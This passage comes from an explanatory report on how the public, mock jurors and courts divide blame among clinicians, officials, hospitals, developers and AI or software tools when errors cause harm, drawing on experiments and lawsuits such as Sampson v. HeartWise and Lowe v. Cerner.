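How capable a machine seems can also affect how much people blame it. For *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart asked 347 people about a farming company whose robot chose a fertiliser despite having calculated a 20 per cent chance that it would pollute the groundwater. The simplest version of the robot had no concept of pollution or human health. A more sophisticated version had both concepts and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking, and the most sophisticated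 also had something like emotions. Participants blamed the simplest version much less than the other two, but adding emotions made no significant difference.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that people move blame from the company to the machine when the machine is sophisticated enough. Participants thought it more wrong for the company to use the simplest robot, and they tended to blame the company more when it did. But the difference in blame fell just short of statistical significance, so the evidence that blame moved is weak. The human party was also a company that had handed over the whole job, so the result is more relevant to a hospital that lets a tool act by itself than to a radiologist who checks the tool's work.

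### A nurse and a triage system

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, reports the experiments closest to a hospital setting. In its vignettes, an AI triage system, which sorts patients by urgency, wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the hospital IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

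The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's control over the system. In one version, the system's decisions needed the nurse's authorisation ("human in the loop"). In another, the nurse intervened only when necessary ("human on the loop"). In the third, the nurse had no real control once the system was running ("human out of the loop"). Participants judged the nurse almost identically in the first two versions, although regulators and scholars attach considerable importance to the difference between them.

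The nurse's responsibility rating changed greatly only in the version where the nurse had no control, by more than 1.39 standard deviations. The ratings for the IT staff and the board also changed, while the system's rating stayed much the same in all three versions. Presumably the nurse's rating fell and those of the IT staff and board rose, which would mean that taking control away from the nurse shifted responsibility to other people rather than to the system.

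The second experiment, with 520 people, varied how well the system was designed. A well-designed system responded to the considerations the people involved thought important, and at least one person understood its abilities and limits. When the system did not meet these conditions, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their rating of the nurse's responsibility barely changed.

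This result bears on two parts of Elish's argument. The people with more control did not escape blame, because participants noticed the design failure and held them responsible for it. But participants did not blame the nurse any less as a result. If people judge the brain-scan case in the same way, proof that the hospital never tested its tool on thin bleeds would make them blame the hospital more without blaming the radiologist less. The two experiments cover only 780 of the project's 3,700 participants, so the remaining results could change these conclusions.

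### Experiments on public decisions

Critics of algorithms in government worry that officials who follow a bad recommendation might escape blame by pointing to the software, and that officials who reject a good one might attract extra blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested both possibilities in preregistered experiments, reported in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. American readers learned that a judge had given a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison, and that the driver had then killed a pedestrian. The judge had decided alone, or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

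In the first experiment, with 2,765 people, a judge who followed the algorithm's advice to grant probation received slightly more blame than one who decided alone, by 9 per cent of the scale. A judge who rejected its advice to imprison the driver also received slightly more, by 6 per cent. The difference between following and rejecting the advice was not significant, nor was the difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person. In a second experiment, with 1,423 people, none of the differences in the judge's blame was significant. These results suggest that the algorithm's advice did not protect the judge from blame or add much to it.

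Readers blamed the algorithm when the judge had followed it, but they did not blame the judge any less. Some apparently felt that the judge had given up a duty to decide. Those who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement assigned more blame, and one respondent said that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues treat this explanation cautiously because the statistical evidence for it is not very robust, though the explanation resembles the legal rule that officials must not hand over a decision that a statute leaves to them.

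The result is harder to apply to a benefits officer. The judge erred by being too lenient, which in benefits work would mean paying a fraudulent claim. In the overpayment case, the officer errs by being too harsh, and the equivalent for a judge would be jailing someone who would not have offended again. Ozer and colleagues could not test that error, because nobody can know what a jailed person would have done if released.

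In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) studied blame for the agency rather than the official, in a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held agencies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by staff. But they assigned more responsibility to an agency that had developed the algorithm itself than to one that had used an outside developer. An agency may therefore avoid little blame by pointing to "the system", but more if it can also point to a supplier. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could weaken accountability in this way. Only part of this difference in blame seems justified, since the agency still chose the tool.

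The most direct test involving a benefits claimant measured perceived fairness rather than blame. For *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (2023), Treyger, Taylor and colleagues surveyed 5,000 Americans about a person who was entitled to unemployment benefit but lost it because of a mistaken suspicion of fraud. When an AI algorithm had flagged the claim, 70 per cent called the process unfair, compared with 41.5 per cent when officials had flagged it.

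Part of this difference came from the order of the stories, because some participants had already read about an AI that rejected a qualified job applicant. Among those who first read about human recruiters, the figures were 65 and 40 per cent. Participants also thought the algorithm was more likely to make too many errors, but not significantly more likely to be biased. They were slightly more willing to take legal action over an algorithm's decision than over a human's. The study compared officials alone with a machine alone, so it cannot show how people would judge an officer who confirmed the machine's mistake.

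A failure can also damage trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people, covering unemployment and disability benefits among other services. Participants were more likely to generalize from one government algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one official's failure to another official. The researchers attribute this to a belief that algorithms are much alike, whereas people differ. They also found that such failures could make people less willing to apply for public services.

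These studies measured expectations, not blame, but they suggest another reason an agency might prefer to blame an officer. If it attributes the warehouse worker's debt to software, the public may doubt all its systems, including sound ones. Longoni and colleagues did not test whether agencies act on this incentive. None of the public-sector experiments measured how people divide blame for a wrong benefits decision between an officer and a tool, so the evidence on the overpayment case is indirect.

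### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different scales. Hohenstein and Jung's percentages may exaggerate how much blame the AI took from the human. Ozer and colleagues used separate ratings, and their readers blamed the algorithm without excusing the judge. The scale cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Awad and colleagues' readers could rate each driver freely and still blamed the machine less than the human when both were at fault.

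Blame probably also depends on whether the story presents the machine as part of a team. When a person works with the machine, readers may ask which of the two was free to decide, and the answer is usually the person. When a machine works alone, as the fertiliser robot did, they may ask whether it could have understood the danger. This would explain why the robot's apparent mental abilities affected how much people blamed it, while those of the bank's AI did not. Nyilasy and colleagues argue that people judge an AI teammate differently from an AI tool, but they did not compare the two descriptions. Most hospitals and agencies present their software as a tool, so the effect there may differ in size from the one found in banking.

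Whether a person could override the AI seems to affect blame more than whether they did. The nurse's rating depended on whether the nurse could intervene, and participants blamed the judge similarly for following advice and for rejecting it. A radiologist or benefits officer with a formal right to override could therefore be blamed even if their workload makes that right almost impossible to use. The experiments did not test this directly, because their stories rarely describe time pressure or an employer that punishes overrides.

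The severity of the harm appears to affect how much blame people assign more than how they divide it. In Nyilasy and colleagues' second study, the employee's share was about the same for falsified finances as for wrong file numbers. But participants divided the blame on a slider that always added up to 100, so the study could not show whether total blame increased. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports that people who saw an algorithm's decision as more harmful or unfair blamed its designers and users more, but hardly changed their view of the AI. Making the AI explainable did not change how much blame the designers, users or AI received. If a missed bleed kills the patient instead of delaying treatment, the additional blame may therefore fall almost entirely on people.

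Blame also depends on who is judging. In Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth study, participants assigned the employee about nine points less responsibility when they imagined being the employee than when they judged someone else, although pairing the employee with an AI raised that share by a similar amount in both cases. In Ozer and colleagues' second experiment, a judge who had rejected the algorithm's advice received about 33 per cent more blame from people who trusted experts most than from people who trusted them least. A radiologist who overrides an AI tool may therefore face harsher judgement from a family that trusts the technology than from colleagues who know how often it raises false alarms.

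## How mock jurors judge a doctor who used AI

In the experiments on public decisions, a judge received about as much blame for rejecting an algorithm's advice as for following it. In mock-juror studies, members of the public read an invented lawsuit and say whether the defendant is liable. They seem to treat doctors differently, and tend to judge a doctor more harshly for overriding a tool that turns out to be right. Researchers use invented cases partly because real ones are hard to study. As Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains, most malpractice claims settle out of public view, and the rest can take years to litigate.

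### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the main experiment on radiologists in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 US adults. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. The other 682 read about a radiologist who missed lung cancer in a patient who later died. Everyone answered the same yes-or-no question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Cheng and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). The researchers counted "no" as siding with the patient.

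Each lawsuit came in five versions, which the researchers assigned at random. One did not mention AI. In two versions an AI tool had also missed the abnormality, and in the other two the tool had caught it. Some participants also learned how often the tool was wrong. If it had missed the abnormality, they read that 1 per cent of its all-clear results were wrong (the false omission rate). If it had caught the abnormality, they read that half of its flags were wrong (the false discovery rate). The radiology news site AuntMinnie gives the share who sided with the patient in each version in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

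| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, but 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Without AI, more than half of the participants thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care. When the tool had caught the abnormality that the radiologist missed, that share was 16.6 percentage points higher for the brain bleed and 13.5 points higher for the cancer. When the tool had missed it too, the share did not differ significantly from the share without AI.

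Some of this penalty may be reasonable, because a radiologist has less excuse for missing a bleed when a tool has flagged the scan. Bernstein offers a less flattering explanation in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*: people often assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". The brain-bleed results support this explanation. Once participants learned that half of the tool's flags were wrong, the share siding with the patient fell to 48.8 per cent, not significantly different from the result without AI.

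The evidence from the cancer case is much weaker. Learning about the false flags lowered the share by only 5.6 points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly 136 people in each group. The researchers suggest the two cases may have differed because participants saw one illness and its outcome as more severe than the other. A lawyer who expected error rates to help every radiologist would be relying heavily on one hypothetical case.

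It is also unclear why the 1 per cent figure helped the radiologist who missed the bleed. The researchers think hearing about the tool's mistakes may remind people that perception is fallible, and so make them more forgiving of human mistakes. But participants may instead have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable tool must have been very hard to see. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some participants that 20 per cent of the tool's all-clears were wrong. The first explanation predicts more sympathy for the radiologist than at 1 per cent, and the second predicts less.

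### Why the error rate matters

Suppose the hospital in the brain-scan case scans 1,000 patients, and 20 of them have a bleed. Its tool has 90 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of the bleeds, or 18 of the 20. It also has 90 per cent specificity, meaning that it leaves 90 per cent of the 980 healthy scans unflagged and wrongly flags the other 98. Of its 116 flags, 98 are false, or about 84 per cent, because healthy scans are so much more common than bleeds.

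A radiologist who dismissed a flag from this tool without any further information would usually be right. But nobody sues over a healthy scan correctly reported as normal. The lawsuit concerns one of the 18 true flags, so jurors hear only about a case in which the tool was right. Unless someone tells them about the 98 false flags, they may think the radiologist ignored a nearly infallible warning.

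Real tools can perform similarly. *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* assumes that 2 per cent of head scans show a bleed, as in this example. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study across several centres, AI caught about 96 per cent of bleeds but wrongly flagged 12.65 per cent of the scans without one. If 2 per cent of scans showed a bleed, about 87 per cent of that AI's flags would be false.

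The radiologists in that study missed 12 bleeds, while the AI missed 45. The AI detected all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed, so each of those misses could have led to the type of lawsuit in which mock jurors are harshest. The radiologists also caught all 45 bleeds that the AI missed, but a jury would not hear about those cases.

The patient's lawyer can also use this arithmetic. In the worked example, a scan has a 2 per cent chance of showing a bleed before the tool checks it. After a flag, the chance is 18 in 116, or almost 16 per cent. That is a good reason to look again, especially if the patient is about to receive a drug that could make a bleed worse. A careful radiologist might still reject a flag, since most are false alarms, but that does not justify rejecting one at a glance.

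Low error rates can also sound more impressive than they are. If only 2 per cent of scans show a bleed, a tool that never flagged anything would be wrong in only 2 per cent of its all-clears. The 1 per cent rate that participants read about is only twice as good. The tool in the worked example does better, missing two bleeds among 884 unflagged scans, or about 0.2 per cent. Jurors would probably need an expert to explain this.

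A radiologist can use error rates in court only if the developer or the hospital has measured them, preferably on similar patients. A developer or hospital that is also a defendant may be reluctant to publicise that most of the tool's flags are wrong.

### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues then tested whether how a radiologist works with the AI affects mock jurors' decisions, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). They gave 282 people a case about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with a possible stroke. Doctors wanted to rule out a bleed before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

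AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a study in which participants first read that the law requires radiologists to use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. In one version of the case, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, and 106 of 142 participants (about 75 per cent) found a breach of duty. In the other, the radiologist read the scan without AI and then again with the flag, and 74 of 140 (53 per cent) found a breach. The flag, the mistaken report and the injury were the same in both versions.

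The 53 per cent is close to the 56.3 per cent who found a breach in the earlier experiment when the radiologist had no AI. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's flag may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the tool. This comparison is weaker than the one between the two versions because it relies on separate experiments. The two versions also differed in both the number of readings and whether the first came before the flag, so a radiologist who read the scan twice after seeing the flag might not receive the same benefit. The study did not test cases in which both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed.

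AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and may see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. Deference does not fit this case well, because the radiologist who read the scan only once had rejected the machine's advice. Participants may simply have thought that one reading was too hasty after a warning.

Jurors can reasonably consider the process, but the hospital often controls it. The tool in the brain-scan case reorders the reading list, so a radiologist may guess that a scan has been flagged even before opening it. Hiding the tool's outline until after a first reading would therefore not fully remove its influence on that reading. The hospital would also have to allow time for a second reading, or accept that its radiologists will be easier to blame.

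### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested a concern that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, since the law favours standard care. In March 2020 they gave a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 US adults a scenario in which an AI system advised on treatment for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommended either a standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). Her physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

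Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with people recruited in 2023 and 2024. They added German adults and German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received and whether the AI had recommended it.

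| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 (1,356) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 (1,202) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 (1,358) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 (248) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, mock jurors rated a US physician 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose the physician gave, whether standard or nonstandard. Giving the standard dose added only 0.68 points. In 2023, the AI's support added 0.42 points and the standard dose added 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the 2023 result as a replication, and the ratings follow the same order, but the AI's support raised them only about a third as much as in 2020. People may have become more familiar with AI's mistakes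 by 2023, although the wording of the question and the recruitment methods also differed somewhat.

How a physician can best limit liability depends on what the AI recommends. In the 2023 US sample, rejecting a recommendation for standard care lowered the physician's rating by 0.71 points. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. The German physicians were more lenient overall than the US public, and they rated accepting the unusual dose as highly as accepting the standard one. These physicians all worked at academic hospitals and may not be typical of court-appointed experts.

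When the advice was standard, participants generally judged physicians more harshly for rejecting a correct recommendation than for accepting a wrong one, which is consistent with the radiology experiments. But neither chemotherapy study included a physician who had no AI, so they can show which response to the advice looks more reasonable, but not whether having the advice increases the physician's risk. Lay participants may also have had little idea how dangerous a fivefold difference in dose could be.

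### What a real trial would add

In a US malpractice trial, each side normally calls expert witnesses. The patient's expert could point to the bleed on the scan, and the radiologist's expert could explain why it was easy to miss. The participants in these studies heard from neither expert. Tobia and colleagues suggest that future experiments include opposing experts, partly because jurors might tend to believe whichever expert favours the AI's advice.

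Real jurors also discuss the case before they decide, so a 17-point difference in individual opinions may not produce a 17-point difference in verdicts. Suppose a court picks 12 jurors at random from people who think like those in the brain-bleed experiment. The jury has about a 56 per cent chance of starting with a majority for the patient if no AI was involved, and about a 92 per cent chance if the AI caught the bleed. If the jury tends to follow its initial majority, the AI will affect verdicts more than it affects individual opinions. Discussion could also reduce the effect, for example if one juror points out that these tools raise many false alarms.

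The findings are mainly relevant to the United States, because judges in England usually decide medical negligence claims without a jury. In the United States, jurors' attitudes can affect payments even in cases that never reach trial, because lawyers settle many claims according to what they expect a jury to do, as Tobia and colleagues note. Tacconelli and colleagues think there are still too few real negligence cases about medical AI to replace simulations.

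In all the radiology experiments, participants could judge only the radiologist. Someone who mainly blamed the hospital for a rushed reading, or the developer for a tool full of false alarms, had no way to say so. The experiments therefore cannot test Elish's claim that parties with more control escape blame.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors in the United States to judge harms from generative AI, such as a bad weight-loss plan and the deletion of business data. None of the cases involved a doctor. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Thirty-six per cent of those in the analysis assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally bear fault, and asked everyone to divide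 it again without the AI.

One participant first assigned 10 per cent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. With the AI removed, the same participant gave the victim 25 per cent, the company 30 and the user 45. The company would have had 55 per cent if it had taken over the AI's share. The victim, the user or both received a larger share in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. Some of this increase could be rescaling, because the remaining shares must still add up to 100. By a stricter measure that allows for rescaling, blame moved towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers.

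The radiologist and the hospital are the closest clinical equivalents of the user and the deploying company. If jurors reason in the same way about them, some of the blame they would like to assign to the tool may fall on the radiologist, which would support part of Elish's argument. Some may even fall on the patient. Blame on the patient matters most under the strict rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even 1 per cent at fault receives no compensation. The comparison is loose, however, because a radiologist has a professional duty to the patient that the users in these cases did not have.

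### Blame for following and blame for overriding

In *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued that employers expect physicians to use AI to reduce errors, but still hold them responsible for knowing when to override it. A physician can therefore be at fault for following wrong advice or for failing to follow right advice, often without being able to see how the tool produced the advice. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) quotes them describing this as "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians".

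In a commentary, Patil and colleagues cite evidence from earlier research that people consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, healthcare organisations or regulators. Their explanation, similar to Elish's, is that people think the human operator controls how the technology is used, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" (quoted in Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

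The mock-juror studies suggest that doctors are more likely to be held liable for overriding an AI tool's correct advice than for following its incorrect advice. Doctors who want to avoid liability therefore have a reason to agree with the tool, even when their own judgement is better. English law may protect a doctor who reasonably overrides the tool, but a doctor who expects a lawsuit may still prefer not to rely on that protection.

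Less is known about how mock jurors judge a radiologist who accepts a tool's false alarm, as in the case of the harmless calcium deposit. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiments, the tool's only mistake was to miss something. Mock jurors might be more forgiving of a false alarm because the radiologist was trying to be cautious, or less forgiving because the tool misled someone who was supposed to check it.

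Patil and colleagues want healthcare organisations to do more of the work of deciding when to trust an AI tool. Hospitals could give doctors checklists, track patient outcomes after doctors follow or reject AI advice, and share the results with the doctors. They could also let doctors practise with a tool in simulations before using it on patients. In McCombs School of Business' *Who’s to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), Myers compares the present arrangement to asking pilots to design their aircraft while flying it. Tracking outcomes would also have a legal benefit, because it would produce the local error rates that seemed to help the radiologist in the brain-bleed experiment.

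### Extra tests and other defensive responses

Defensive medicine means ordering tests, or avoiding certain patients or procedures, mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Bernstein told Bettelheim that radiologists might respond to AI by ordering more follow-up scans and examinations, which would raise costs and worry patients. Baird argues in Penn State's account that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because if they disagree and are wrong, lawyers will use the disagreement against them.

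In the worked example, a radiologist who ordered another scan after every flag would order 116 scans, 98 of them for patients with no bleed. If the radiologist would have spotted 17 of the 18 flagged bleeds anyway, the 116 scans would find one more bleed. The extra scans might be worthwhile for a brain bleed in someone about to receive t-PA, but much less so for a condition doctors could safely check again in a few months.

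Bernstein and Baird describe only a risk, because their experiments measured mock jurors' judgements, not what radiologists order. Frakes and Gruber's study of US military hospitals suggests that doctors provide some care for legal reasons, but it cannot show how much extra testing an AI tool's flags would cause.

Interviews give some idea of how doctors might react. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), a study of AI designed to explain its output, all ten physicians worried that relying on AI uncritically could amount to negligence. Some already limited their legal risk by following institutional guidelines or consulting other specialists before prescribing. One worried about how documenting whether they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation could affect their liability. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks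 of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians who discussed psychiatric care also raised medicolegal problems, so the worry extends beyond specialties that read images.

Another defensive response is to avoid the tool. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) explains that physicians who consult AI in a very uncertain case and then depart from its advice may expose themselves to legal risk. They may therefore avoid it in the cases where a second opinion could help most. Avoiding the tool is harder for a radiologist whose hospital runs it on every scan.

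Some institutions also permanently store the AI's findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, a review that links fear of lawsuits to stress among radiologists. A patient's lawyer could use these records to find an AI finding that a radiologist dismissed years earlier. Deleting the findings would remove that risk, but the hospital would lose the data it needs to work out how often the tool is wrong.

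## Who was held responsible in clinical lawsuits, prosecutions and incident reports

In a real lawsuit, unlike a mock-juror study, the injured person chooses whom to sue and often sues several parties. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries linked to AI or other software, some of them outside healthcare. Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, told Stanford Medicine's blog Scope that the courts' signals about AI in particular were "pretty faint". Most of the evidence therefore comes from cases about ordinary software.

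Claimants in these cases pursued different parties depending on what the software did. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the hospital allegedly failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone made a mistake while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine. The defendants in that case were physicians, a technician and a clinic.

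Claims against developers often fail because the claimant can show that the software produced an error but cannot identify the design flaw behind it. Lawton and colleagues expect patients to find the clinician easier to sue, but AI may make those claims harder too. Mello and Guha point out that a tool can work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, which makes it difficult to prove that a physician should have known the output was unreliable for a particular patient.

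Mello and Guha also found that courts do not appear to distinguish AI from older software, so rulings about simple programs could affect later cases about AI. Three of the most relevant rulings came from appeals against summary judgment, in which a judge ends a claim without a trial because the evidence could not support a verdict for the claimant. Reversing such a judgment usually only lets the claim continue. None of the three rulings settled who was at fault.

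### A heart-screening program in Alabama

Joshua Sampson's father died of a congenital heart defect in December 2014, and the family wanted to know whether anyone had inherited it. In August 2015 Sampson, then 29, went to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, owned by two family doctors. The clinic licensed a screening program of up to 31 tests from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal according to set protocols. Nothing in the court's description suggests that the software used AI.

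In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson. His mother testified that the nurse in effect told him he was healthy. Sampson collapsed and died 17 days later from an abnormal heart rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

Several possible safeguards failed. The software rated the measurements from Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. Jeffrey Saylor, one of the clinic's owners, testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound film itself before Sampson died, according to a footnote in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (Justia). Saylor read the EKG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and considered it normal. The cardiologist who testified for Sampson's widow thought the recording was so poor that he would have asked for another.

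The cardiologist mainly criticised the clinic for putting Sampson through this program, which was built for people in their fifties. He said explicitly that he was not criticising HeartWise. The company controlled the choice of tests, the protocols and the advertising. The clinic decided whom to screen, took the measurements and could have referred Sampson to a heart specialist.

Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two owners. The trial judge ended the whole case, but in May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court considered each claim separately and revived part of it (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, FindLaw).

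| Claim | Result of the appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | HeartWise won | Interpretation and diagnosis belonged to the doctors, and the widow had neither pleaded nor proved a design defect |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Claim revived | A jury could find that the company's website helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic |
| Fraud by the clinic | The clinic won | Sampson saw its sign and brochure only after he had arrived for his appointment |
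| Negligence by the doctors and the clinic | Claim revived | They had never asked the trial judge for judgment on this claim |

HeartWise's licence gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* and Bettelheim both say HeartWise escaped liability because of the licence, but the court had other reasons too. It accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering data correctly and for having accurate protocols, but the widow had not alleged mistakes in either, and her experts had not testified to any. She argued on appeal that HeartWise had designed the program negligently, but her complaint had not made that claim.

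The court added that the errors she did allege were errors in medical care. Such claims fall under an Alabama statute that both sides agreed did not cover HeartWise. A future claimant with evidence of a faulty protocol might therefore succeed where this one failed, even if the licence had the same wording. Mello also told Scope that courts have historically refused to enforce product makers' disclaimers of liability for personal injury, though AI software may not count as a product.

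HeartWise also still had to face the fraud claim. Its brochure advertised "a comprehensive screening of cardiovascular and other related abnormalities", while its lawyers told the court the program was a screening tool and not a diagnostic one. Sampson's mother testified that she thought the family had looked at the website together, but she also thought he would have gone on the recommendation of his sister, a nurse. The court left that conflict for a jury. It did not consider whether the advertising was false or had caused the death, because HeartWise had not raised those points before the trial judge.

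The court did not assess the doctors' conduct, because they conceded that they had never sought judgment on the negligence claim. One justice would still have let the judgment in their favour stand, because the widow had not first asked the trial judge to correct the mistake. This differs from Mello and Guha's account, which says the case against the doctors could go to trial because of the allegation that they should have scrutinised the software's output or reached the right answer independently.

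After the appeal, only the clinic and its doctors still faced a negligence claim. This looks like the start of a moral crumple zone, except that they had considerable control, since they could have sent a man with Sampson's family history to a cardiologist. HeartWise had not escaped either. The nurse practitioner who gave Sampson his results, arguably the person nearest to the error, was not a defendant.

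### A monitoring order in Virginia

In April 2016 the surgeon Alexandria Booth removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, aged 25, at the Virginia Hospital Center. Taylor had sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing, so Booth wanted a monitor to measure his blood oxygen continuously and sound an alarm if it fell. At 4:34 that afternoon she ordered the monitoring through Cerner's software for sending medical orders, which was not AI.

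The ordering screen showed a start time of 4:34 p.m. Booth chose "daily" and "once" from its menus. She did not know that choosing "once" moved the start to 10 a.m. the next day, a default the hospital had set to suit its pharmacy. The screen still showed 4:34 p.m. The true start time appeared only on a later screen, at the end of a list of 30 orders. Booth would have had to scroll to see it, but the software let her sign the whole list without scrolling.

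Nurses checked Taylor at 5:01 a.m. but missed the next check, due at about 9. Booth found him unresponsive around 10:30. He suffered brain damage and can no longer walk or wash independently.

The hospital and Cerner each controlled part of what went wrong. The hospital chose the 10 a.m. default, and Cerner built a display that the hospital could not change. Without the default, the time on the ordering screen would have been correct. If the display had updated, Booth would have had a good chance of noticing the change.

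Cerner had also received a warning in 2009, when a doctor at another hospital complained that the software had delayed a patient's medication until the next day. The company responded by making the start time more brightly coloured on that hospital's system.

Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, sued the hospital and Booth's employer, and they settled. She also sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge ended that case, partly because her experts had not ruled out the hospital, the surgeon and the nurses as causes of the injury. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed by two judges to one in *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022).

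The majority explained that under Virginia law an injury can have several legal causes, so Lowe had to show only that Cerner's negligence was one of them. To blame someone else entirely, Cerner had to prove that its own negligence had not contributed at all. The majority sent two claims to trial, one over the software's design and one over the failure to warn users about it. It did not find the software defective, and its opinion does not bind later courts.

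The dissenting judge, J. Harvie Wilkinson, blamed the people who cared for Taylor. Booth had overlooked a start time that the final list displayed correctly. Staff had not acted on the anaesthetist's separate handwritten order for the same monitoring, and had gone about five and a half hours without a check that Booth wanted every four hours. Wilkinson thought Lowe had sued Cerner only because it "has a deep pocket", and noted that the hospital had used the software for six years without mishap.

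The staff's lapses show that people at the hospital could have prevented the injury. But six years without a known accident is weak evidence that the display was safe. The display misled users only when they chose certain options, and most patients whose monitoring started late would probably have come to no harm.

Lowe's lawsuits did not produce a moral crumple zone. Booth had only partial control, but the claims over her mistake were against her employer and the hospital, and Cerner still faced a trial. Her testimony also supported Lowe's argument that Cerner's design fell below what users could reasonably expect, because she said that the display had misled her and that a competitor's software at another medical centre had not caused this problem. Wilkinson's approach would have come closer to a crumple zone, because it would have freed Cerner from liability and attributed the whole injury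 to the surgeon's and nurses' mistakes.

### A prescribing program in New Jersey

Michelle Skounakis had been receiving weight-loss treatment for almost six months when her progress stalled. Her doctor, Melissa Sotillo, was following an ordinary, non-AI computer program designed by a company called Dr. G's. Skounakis had already been prescribed phendimetrazine, an appetite suppressant, and Sotillo now prescribed Cytomel, a thyroid hormone. Skounakis died of a blocked coronary artery within fifteen days.

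Skounakis's husband sued the doctor, Sotillo, as well as her practice and the company. His medical expert, the cardiologist Bruce Decter, thought both the doctor and the program had fallen below the standard of care. He said Sotillo had not taken a full history or examined Skounakis properly. She had also prescribed the drugs although Skounakis's body mass index was below 30, the minimum stated in the consent form. He criticised the program for including a combination of drugs with "well known" dangers.

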